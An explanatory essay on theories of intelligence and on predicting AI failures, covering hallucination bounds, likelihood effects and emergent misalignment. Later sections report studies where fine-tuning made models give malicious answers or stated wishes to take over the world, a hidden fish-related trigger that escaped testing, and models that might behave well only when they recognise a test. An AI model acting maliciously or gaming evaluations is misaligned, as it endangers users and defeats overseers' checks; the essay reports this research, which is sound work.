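The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but if that number is 100, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 10³⁰. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial". In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that a bad choice can make a supposedly ideal agent behave very badly, and concluded that the measure is subjective. The formula also gives very high weight to the simplest problems, as *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*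 (2013) objects, so a task as complex as running a hospital would count for almost nothing.

Hutter's AIXI is the supposedly ideal agent. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, favours the short ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure if both use the same reference machine (in effect, the same programming language). But it would need unlimited computing power.

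A builder who accepted the definition could try to approximate AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues described a program that did this by considering a much smaller family of explanations and sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned to play a simplified Pac-Man, but today's leading systems don't descend from it. The definition may have had more influence as a goal, since DeepMind became famous for a single program that learned to play dozens of Atari games. That program, however, combined a neural network with an older method of reinforcement learning.

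### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter quote a psychologist who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". François Chollet, a software engineer who co-founded ARC Prize, built a theory on a similar idea in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. What matters is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it hasn't met. In simplified form, his measure for each task is

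skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with almost no relevant knowledge and become equally good at a game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000, the faster learner scores about 100 times higher. Chollet's exact version also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it either.

He therefore made a test called ARC. In each puzzle of the original version, a player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, numbers and shapes. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses games.

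A builder who agreed with Chollet would look for systems that learn a lot from a few examples. Some entrants in the 2024 ARC contest tried this by giving a model a little extra training on each puzzle's own examples before it answered. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung trained a network with only 7 million parameters that solved about 45 percent of the original benchmark's test puzzles, more than many language models thousands of times its size. But her network could solve only the kinds of puzzles she had trained it on, and large general-purpose models such as Astra have since done very well on ARC's tests.

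Those models' scores don't show that they are highly intelligent by Chollet's definition. His formula divides skill by experience, and language models have trained on trillions of words. A benchmark score measures only the skill. ARC Prize also reports what each test cost to run, but not the cost of training. The benchmarks have given builders a target, and some have invented new methods to reach it, but the definition itself doesn't include a method for learning efficiently.

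### Breaking a hard function into easy ones

Poggio's theory is mainly about the tasks that intelligent systems have to learn. He thinks useful tasks can be broken into small steps that each depend on only a few variables, a property he calls sparse compositionality. For example, predicting the winner of an eight-player knockout tournament from the players' strengths involves eight variables, but the prediction can be broken into seven matches, each involving only two.

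Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, worked out how much a network can save by using such a structure. They compared shallow networks, which have a single layer of units between input and output, with deep ones, which have several. Suppose the correct answer is a function of *n* variables and the network must get within ε of it everywhere. A shallow network needs on the order of

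ε^(−n/m)

units, while a deep network arranged like the tournament needs on the order of

(n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

Here *m* describes how smooth the function is. If *m* is 1, the function's slopes are continuous and limited in size. If *m* is 2, the slopes of those slopes are too, and so on. With eight variables, an error of 0.1 and *m* equal to 1, the shallow network needs about 100 million units, and the deep one needs 700.

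A grid illustrates the reason. If a function's slope is limited, someone can divide each variable's range into about ten intervals and treat the function as roughly constant within each cell. A grid for eight variables has 10⁸ cells, while the tournament needs only seven two-variable grids of 100 cells each, or 700 cells in total.

The saving depends heavily on smoothness:

| Smoothness, *m* | Shallow network | Deep network |
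|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so the last row means only that the deep network's advantage has disappeared, not that the shallow network is better. The shallow network's figure is the best possible only if the builder knows nothing about the function except its smoothness.

The theorem mostly explains networks that people had already built. Convolutional networks, in which each unit looks at a small patch of the layer below, date from around 1980 and were recognising images very well long before 2016. Poggio and colleagues quote an earlier admission that learning theory offered no general argument for using many layers, even though the visual cortex has them and layered systems worked better in several applications. Their theorem supplied such an argument. Convolutional networks also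 reuse the same weights on every patch, but the exponential advantage comes from looking at small patches, not from the reuse. Developers still reuse weights because it leaves fewer parameters to train.

The theorem gives less guidance about transformers, which can use many other words when processing each word. The developer doesn't wire in a tree, so training has to find any useful structure. In their 2026 essay, Poggio and Gabrieli extend the theory to every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. A computer works in small steps with a few inputs each, so those steps always form a structure of the right kind. The extended theory is less useful to a builder because it counts nearly every task anyone would want a machine to do as compositional, and the builder still doesn't know what the structure of a given task is.

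Training may also fail to find it. Suppose a network must learn to tell whether an odd number of 50 switches are on. A program can do this in 49 steps, each combining one more switch with the answer so far. But any 49 of the switches give no clue to the answer without the last one, so a network that starts without these steps built in gets almost no information about which way to adjust its parameters. Poggio and Gabrieli propose a second principle, "genericity", to explain why training usually does better than this. They suggest that the functions people care about contain simple signals, such as a single input that is informative by itself. They describe this principle as more conjectural than sparse compositionality.

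One way around the problem is to train a model on the steps as well as the final answer, so that it learns to update a running answer one switch at a time. In 2023 Eran Malach proved that even very simple next-word predictors can learn any efficiently computable function from worked steps like these. Developers had already noticed that language models did better when they wrote out their working.

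### Prediction, cooperation and compression

Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as prediction, regardless of what does the predicting. He told Poggio Lab that it makes little sense to call bacteria and mushrooms unintelligent, because they respond to their surroundings in ways that keep them alive. A brain does this better by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best one.

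If Agüera y Arcas is right, a builder should train a large system to predict. Developers did so, but they didn't get the idea from him, since he came to believe that prediction was enough only after seeing what LaMDA could do. His theory also leaves the choice of network mostly open. A transformer goes back over its whole context for every word it writes, while a recurrent network carries a running summary forward and could save much of that work. He thinks either could compute whatever the other can, given a long enough context. His interviewer, John Gabrieli, replied that Norbert Wiener's mathematical series could also approximate any function, but that this didn't show what anyone could get them to learn in practice, and Agüera y Arcas agreed.

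His more distinctive claim is that bigger intelligences form when smaller ones cooperate. His team ran an experiment that started with thousands of strings of 64 random bytes. A computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as a single program that could rewrite itself, and split them again. After a few million rounds, self-copying programs appeared. They appeared even when the team turned random mutation off, which surprised him. He takes the experiment as a model of how life begins and grows more complex by combining parts, though he says the mathematics isn't finished. The experiment supports his account of life more than his account of minds, because copying is far simpler than intelligence.

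This claim gives builders a direction to pursue. His team studies how groups of AI agents might form a larger intelligence together, instead of only making single models bigger. Other developers also use teams of agents, often just to divide up a long job. The theory would deserve credit only if a team of agents beat a single model using the same amount of computing, in ways the theory had predicted.

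Another theory reduces intelligence to compression, which is closely related to prediction because a program that predicts text well can give short codes to the words it expects. Wolff (2015), in *The SP Theory of Intelligence*, argued that perception, reasoning and learning all work by finding patterns that match and merging them. He built a computer model that stores patterns instead of adjusting connection strengths, as neural networks do. He admitted that it had won no competitions and that no company had adopted it, but thought it had firmer foundations than neural networks. A language model's usual training also amounts to compressing text, so two builders could agree that intelligence is compression and still build very different machines.

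### Copying the neocortex

Hawkins's theory is much more specific about what to build. He claims that brain science has to come first and that a machine needs three features of the neocortex. In IEEE Spectrum, he explains that the neocortex has dozens of regions that do different jobs but are nearly identical in detail, which suggests to him that they all run the same algorithm. He believes that every region learns three-dimensional models of objects. A photograph shows how a stapler looks from one side, but an engineer's computer drawing records where each part is, so a person can use it to work out how the stapler looks from any side. In Hawkins's theory, each region builds something like the drawing by combining what it senses with where the eye or finger has moved. He later called this the Thousand Brains theory, because thousands of small units each have their own model of an object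 and vote on what it is.

He also gives a reason to represent each idea with a few active cells out of many. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cells represent "cat". If five die, 95 remain, and the pattern is still easy to recognise. In an ordinary computer code, changing one bit can turn a word into an unrelated one. Another set of 100 cells chosen at random would share only one with the "cat" set on average, so a brain can hold "cat", "dog" and "monkey" in mind at once without mixing them up.

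Numenta, Hawkins's company, used these ideas to make software that learned the normal patterns in data such as server measurements and flagged unusual ones. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, also uses them in Monty, an open-source system it develops. Monty moves a sensor over an object, stores each feature with its location, and lets several learning modules vote. In tests published in 2025, Monty learned to recognise 77 household objects and their orientations from little training, and could learn new objects without forgetting the old ones.

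The theory has led to a new design with some of the advantages that Hawkins promised. But Monty's success at recognising objects such as mugs doesn't show that the same method works for language or mathematics. Hawkins could still be right about how brains learn so quickly, and robot builders in particular might benefit.

### What if there is no single principle?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that looking for the principle of intelligence was a mistake. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he wrote of human intelligence, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought a mind consists of many simple processes, each fairly stupid and imperfect, and gets its power from their variety. When one method fails, a person can try another, look at the problem differently, or fall back on an older habit that used to work.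 Minsky told Web of Stories that animals likewise have no survival instinct, only a collection of mechanisms that each help in some situations.

Minsky had a practical reason for this view. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he recalls that early chess programs couldn't read printed letters, programs that read letters couldn't prove theorems, and nobody knew how to combine them. A builder who followed Minsky would write many different methods and ways to choose between them. Developers do something like this when they connect a language model to a calculator, a search engine and a program that checks its work. AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with a separate scoring program, is another example.

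But a single network can now play chess, read letters and prove theorems, though nobody wrote a separate method for each. This counts against Minsky's view as advice to builders. It doesn't refute his view of minds, because training may have produced many different methods inside the network. His claim also allows for a separate theory of each method, just as doctors have good theories of the heart, lungs and liver even though no single principle explains how all three work.

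The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related objection to ranking all minds on one scale. It argues that an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is no evidence of broader abilities. This is a problem for anyone using Legg and Hutter's Υ to choose a system. Two agents could have the same total because one was good at games and the other at navigation, and a builder who needed a navigator could not use the total to choose between them.

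Kelly wants a theory but concedes that there may not be a general one, in which case he would rather find out soon. In an earlier essay on The Technium, he suggested that intelligence has many ingredients, and that their combined effect will be hard to visualise even after people have identified them. He compares a list of these ingredients to the periodic table, which chemists had to compile before physicists could explain atoms. In his 2026 essay, he imagines a theory that would specify how much energy and data each unit of learning requires. That would easily pass the builder's test, because a company could calculate how much it could still improve. None of the theories above includes such a figure.

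### Is intelligence intelligible in principle?

Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity is nowhere near understanding intelligence, but they think people eventually could. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on their book's website, gives four reasons.

Claims that something is beyond science have a poor record. As late as 1903, Lord Kelvin thought that living things depended on a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. He was wrong, as were many others who mistook their own ignorance for a fact about the world. This record is a good reply to anyone who thinks minds are magic, but a weaker one to Minsky or Kelly, who expect intelligence to be complicated, not supernatural. Biologists abandoned the vital principle, but they still can't design an animal from a formula. Some claims about limits have also held up, such as Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will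 stop.

**Regularity.** Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when something happens again and again, there is usually a pattern to understand. Bees build hives but not dams, whereas much the same genes gave humans brains that could make stone axes and, much later, nuclear reactors. If each task needed its own principle, our ancestors' brains couldn't have been ready for physics. This is strong evidence that human abilities have something in common. The weak point is that getting from axes to reactors took thousands of generations of people who wrote down and taught what they had learned, and Minsky counted this inheritance among the many sources of a mind's power. The common factor might also be a way of learning. A theory of learning would then explain that factor, but not everything that people learn.

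Scientists know a lot about single brain cells, and everyone knows that people slam doors when they are angry, but we know little about what lies in between, and people ought to be able to fill that gap. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain, so she must know some structure that she can't state. They also mention patients with amnesia who repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, which suggests that the brain is repeating a stable calculation.

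These examples show that behaviour isn't random, but not that it has a simple explanation. A computer program with a million arbitrary rules would also output the same joke every time it got the same input. A mother's skill comes from years of experience with one person and a brain similar to theirs, not from a theory, and it wouldn't help her build a mind.

**Progress so far.** Yudkowsky and Soares say their main reason is that mathematicians have already found precise answers to questions that once seemed hopelessly vague, such as how well evidence supports an explanation. Suppose your lamp goes out. "A witch did it" would fit a thousand other events just as well, so it gives this one a probability of perhaps 0.001. If "the bulb has failed" gives it a probability of 0.9, the evidence favours the bulb by a factor of 900. You would still have to combine that with how likely you thought each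 explanation was beforehand. Solomonoff's theory supplies those starting probabilities by giving shorter explanations more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments.

This is progress on describing ideal reasoning, and it partly answers those who doubt that any general principles exist. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, which is also true of AIXI. A builder has to find shortcuts that work with limited time and memory, and a theory of those shortcuts seems to be missing.

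Yudkowsky and Soares's other example of progress is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. People understand all of its principles because programmers wrote it by hand. But Legg and Hutter had already used Deep Blue as an example of a system that lacks general intelligence. They wrote that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Understanding Deep Blue is therefore poor evidence that people can understand a more general system.

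Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be no short and complete description of how a language model works. They compare it to a burning log. Nobody can predict which ember will fly off first, but chemists know what fire is, and engineers can use that knowledge to control it. The comparison makes it plausible that people could understand intelligence without being able to explain every detail of every model. How useful such a theory would be to a builder depends largely on which details it leaves out. A furnace designer doesn't care which ember flies off first, but a company that sells a language model may care a great deal about one strange answer.

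## Can the failures of an AI system be predicted without a theory?

A company that worries about strange answers can test its model before selling it. Suppose it tries 3,000 requests and the model handles every one correctly. If the model fails on a share *p* of requests and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the company can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in a million, the company would need three million clean tests.

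This calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are independent, which 3,000 versions of one question are not. Vansh Gupta and colleagues at ETH Zurich, in another 2026 paper titled *Position*, complain that many studies of misbehaving models use only about 50 questions, sometimes fewer than ten. Fifty tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent.

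The second assumption is that people will use the model for the same sorts of things the company tested.

### What happens when use differs from the tests?

Distribution shift can make a good test result worthless. Suppose that one test request in 10,000 is about drug doses, and the model gets a tenth of those wrong and all the others right. Its failure rate in testing is one in 100,000, so 3,000 tests have a 97 percent chance of finding no failures. A hospital that asked only about drug doses would get a wrong answer one time in ten.

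In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model with a fault like this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The researchers then asked the model eight everyday questions 100 times each, such as how to make a quick buck, and got no harmful answers. If those had been 800 independent tests, they would have ruled out failure rates above 0.4 percent. But when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 percent of the answers were harmful. When they said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent were. A tester who had only the finished model and hadn't seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about the sea.

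Aircraft designers have the same problem, since they can't fly a new aeroplane in every kind of weather. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, point out that these engineers know what it means to change the wind speed or the angle of descent. Physics connects one condition to another, so a test in one wind helps predict how the aeroplane will fly in another. AI researchers choose their test tasks case by case and have no general way to work out how two tasks are related.

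A task theory would describe tasks by measurable features, so that researchers could break them into parts, build new versions of them, and estimate how much time and energy each needs. In one example from Thórisson and colleagues, a 2-kilogram car has to travel 8 metres without friction. They use Newton's laws to calculate that it will take 9.9 seconds at a steady power of 0.15 watts. The time grows with the cube root of the mass, so researchers can calculate, without building a second car, that one twice as heavy would take 26 percent longer. By contrast, nobody can calculate how many more mistakes a language model will make if a contract is twice as long.

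Thórisson and colleagues admit that no such theory exists yet and that researchers will have to build it piece by piece. They began with physical tasks because those have features that anyone can measure. It's much less obvious how to measure the distance between a road trip and a fishing trip. Their proposal also deliberately leaves out the system's "mind", so researchers would need a theory of the learner as well to predict failures. That would be part of the theory of robustness that Dietterich says is missing. He told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers should work closely with engineers and biologists to develop it.

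### Can theory predict when a model will make things up?

Theorists can sometimes predict failures from the way developers train a model, without looking inside it. The best example is hallucination, in which a model states something plausible but false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

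Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can learn someone's birthday only by seeing it. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all of them true, and 20 million are about people who appear only once. Alan Turing found that the share of one-off items in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. For example, if 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings should be of a new species. Similarly, if the text continued, about 20 percent of the next birthday statements would be about people it hadn't mentioned.

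Next-word training pushes a model to match real frequencies, so it assigns about 20 percent of its probability to birthday statements that weren't in its training data. But it can't determine which of 365 dates is right for each person in them, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

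Here *s* is the share of one-off statements, *N* is the number of statements, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and it should be small after ordinary next-word training. With *N* at 100 million and *s* at 20 percent, the error rate is at least 18 percent minus δ. With a million statements, the minimum falls below 8 percent, and with ten thousand the formula sets no minimum above zero.

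People knew that language models made things up long before Kalai and Vempala (2023) published the first version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, so hallucination itself was not a new prediction. But the theory does predict which facts a model will get wrong, and that cleaner data won't prevent these errors. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for next-word training to cause errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear several times in the training text. Models were notorious for inventing references to books and articles, many of which do appear more than once, so those errors probably have another cause.

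Errors in counting letters have another cause. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, which receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

Later research supports the general idea better than the exact numbers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the strength of the relationship between one-off facts and errors varies a lot with the model and the data. It also reports reducing hallucination by making models overconfident about facts they had learned well, as the theory suggests. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound guarantees nothing once the training text is too large compared with the number of possible unseen statements, and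 derives new bounds to complement the old ones.

The bound applies to models trained only to predict text. A program could never hallucinate if it looked answers up in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think later training fails to teach language models to admit ignorance partly because of how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 30 percent sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If the benchmark also deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". This part of their explanation requires only simple arithmetic, and developers could act on it by changing the scoring.

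### Why would a likely answer be easier to get right?

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes a different kind of prediction from the same fact about training. It compares language models to humans, who get backaches partly because our spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. A model trained to predict text should likewise show traces of that origin when people use it for something else. In particular, it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

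One such task is decoding a message in which somebody has moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits the code, so a perfect decoder could ignore how odd it sounds. An imperfect decoder can't be sure which sentence fits. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 if the right sentence is the answer, and 0.02 if a wrong one is. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, multiplying each probability by how common its sentence is gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, and the model outputs the wrong sentence.

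McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences from a news site and made unlikely versions by swapping in odd words and shuffling the result, which produced nonsense such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the sentences were encoded, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of the likely ones but only 13 percent of the unlikely ones. When it had to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, it scored 97 percent if the answer was likely and 53 percent if it was unlikely.

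They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the calculation people use to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A year later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason step by step before answering. This was a harder test of the theory, because the prediction was made before the model existed and the new training might have removed the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

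The effect of rare tasks had shrunk more. At first, o1 seemed to do about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but needed far more reasoning than for first letters.

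McCoy and colleagues predicted which of two tasks would be harder, not how often a model would fail at either. They did not claim that a model couldn't do the harder task, and they suggested that letting models run code might help. A user could still apply their result without mathematics, by checking the output more carefully when the right answer would look strange.

### What if the theory is wrong about which systems fail?

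Before deep learning became popular, theorists had a standard explanation of when a trained system would work on new examples. A system that can learn only a limited range of patterns is unlikely to fit the training data well by luck, so if it does fit, it has probably learned a real pattern. A system flexible enough to fit anything could have memorised its examples, so theorists couldn't guarantee that it would work on new ones.

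In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals tested whether this explained the success of neural networks. They took 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries, and gave each picture a random label. Standard networks memorised the labels and reached almost perfect accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures they could do no better than guessing, which is right about 10 percent of the time.

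With the correct labels, the same networks got most of the new pictures right. They were evidently flexible enough to memorise all the training data, but they still learned something useful. The old mathematics was still correct, but it guaranteed nothing useful about these networks, so it couldn't explain why they worked. Anyone who took the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure would have rejected a method that worked very well.

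The networks could memorise random labels even when trained with techniques that discourage memorising, such as weight decay, and they still did fairly well on real labels without them. This was evidence against crediting those techniques with the networks' success, as some people had. The network and the training method were the same in the successful and unsuccessful cases, so neither could explain the difference without some account of the data.

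### Did anyone foresee emergent misalignment?

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a failure they had found by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The researchers gave the models no sign that anything was wrong with the code (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and a stated wish to take over the world. Models trained on secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

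After the emergent misalignment results were published, some people said they had expected them. The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's reply that the team had surveyed researchers before publishing, and that those who didn't know the results hadn't expected them. The survey is better evidence than people's later recollections of what they would have predicted.

The failure was real but less common than the most striking examples suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that about 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6 percent were on 48 questions chosen in advance. After reproducing the effect in GPT-4o, they tested 12 models whose parameters are public. Only two were consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, and both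 had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

The measured rate also depends on how the answers are graded. Researchers usually use another model as the judge, and when Gupta and colleagues changed the judge and the cut-off for the same set of answers, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, and 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore be general damage that any odd training causes. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*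 (2026) reports higher rates, between 26.8 and 34.5 percent, for models trained on medical, financial or sports data.

### Can researchers explain it now?

Researchers proposed several explanations once they knew about the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They broke its internal activity into about two million features and found one that was especially active in passages about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. In some cases, the feature also revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did.

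The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues instead that the model loses the restraints OpenAI had added and goes back to predicting text. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the best-behaved models got worse by the largest amount, which fits this idea, though such models might just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that the training rewards malice in one area without rewarding good behaviour elsewhere.

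In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim that anyone can predict, before fine-tuning starts, which questions will get the most harmful answers. They reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. When a model reads a question, it produces long lists of numbers, which tend to be similar for similar questions. They averaged the lists for the fine-tuning questions, then measured how far the lists for each of 822 other questions were from this average. After fine-tuning, closer questions usually got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data. Distance made no difference to harmfulness when they told a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it.

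Their result partly answers how far a road trip is from a fishing trip, at least for one model. It is weaker as a forecast than it looks, because the published correlations come from whichever of the model's layers gave the best results. Someone making a real forecast would have to choose the layer first, although many layers gave similar results. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its scores afterwards, so the relationship probably isn't due to chance.

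This is an empirical law, so it doesn't explain why training on insecure code would make a model malicious. Nobody could have used it in 2024, because researchers measured it only in models they already knew to be misaligned.

Developers also found remedies without settling how to explain the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping the training early avoided the problem while keeping an average of 93 percent of what the models had learned. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found that misaligned models given up to 10,000 harmless examples still misbehaved if a request looked like the original coding tasks. Those models had passed the usual tests, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the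 remedy had worked.

### Why were some failures easier to predict?

Theorists used what training rewards to predict that language models would hallucinate and would struggle when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. The bound on hallucination holds for every model that matches the frequencies in its training text, whatever its design. McCoy's prediction applies to any model that has learned to predict text and is still somewhat unsure of the answer. Nearly all the models that training could have produced would fail in these ways, so theorists didn't need to know which one it would produce.

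Emergent misalignment is different because two very different models could have fitted the 6,000 training examples equally well. One writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged, while the other writes it because it is malicious in general. Both would have a low loss, so nobody could tell from the loss which one to expect. The random-label experiment presented the same problem, since a network can fit correctly labelled pictures either by memorising them or by learning what a cat looks like.

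To predict failures of this kind, researchers need to know which of the possible solutions training will find. This is a question for a theory of learning, and they have only part of the answer. In 2026 Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that training reaches the generally malicious solution more easily than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that this is because the model already learned a malicious character before any fine-tuning and can draw on it. If that's right, which solution training finds depends mostly on the original training text, and data is what theorists know least about.

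None of the successful predictions came from a theory of intelligence. Kalai and McCoy used statistics and the training objective, and Li's team used a measured correlation. A general definition such as Legg and Hutter's wouldn't have helped predict any of these failures, because it gives only a total score.

Even an incomplete theory can greatly reduce the testing needed if it suggests the right questions. Dubiński's team could have asked the fish-recipe model the everyday questions thousands of times without learning much. A tester who suspected that questions about the sea were dangerous would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer after asking 70 times about quick money in the maritime industry.

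## Does making AI safe require more theory than making it capable?

Developers can make a model more capable by trial and error. If a change makes it worse at programming, they will find out from the next benchmark run and can undo the change. This works well because the test is easy to run and a bad result does no harm. Some people think that making a model safe requires understanding it better than making it capable does, because developers can't learn by trial and error from failures they never see or can't recover from. For example, a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, fail once in ten million uses, or do harm that nobody can undo.

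Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give a careful version of this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They worry about plans to have AI agents do alignment research. A capability researcher can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and score it again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but can't safely give it that chance. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real system, a judgement nobody has a good way to check.

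Combining evidence from several studies is also difficult because the studies may share mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that five studies each have a 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, the chance that all five pass it is at least 5 percent, which is 5,000 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be more common when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model have the same training. Training on human approval also tends to remove only the errors that reviewers notice.

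Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, and later experiments helped to correct them. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a company could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake in its safety assessment.

The argument applies to failures that are hard to test for, which include some capability failures and only some safety failures. Anyone can easily test whether a known trick gets harmful answers from a model, but Kirgis's team needed experts to judge whether AI agents had done good research.

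### Alchemists and a submersible

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on their book's website, and compare AI alignment to alchemy. If alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, all of them would have failed, as would any plan for treating rabies from doctors who believed in the four humours. So Yudkowsky and Soares aren't reassured that AI companies have several safety plans. In a mature field, they argue, experts would know how a system's internal workings change as it gets smarter, and which measurements to worry about.

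Rabies is an awkward example for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a partial theory and a fairly safe way to test the vaccine were enough for Louis Pasteur. When he began vaccinating people bitten by rabid dogs in 1885, he knew that infectious agents cause disease and that a weakened form can protect against it. He didn't know what this agent was, and decades would pass before anyone could see the virus. But he had already tried the vaccine on dogs. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that there is no equivalent of the dogs for testing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a weaker system might behave quite differently.

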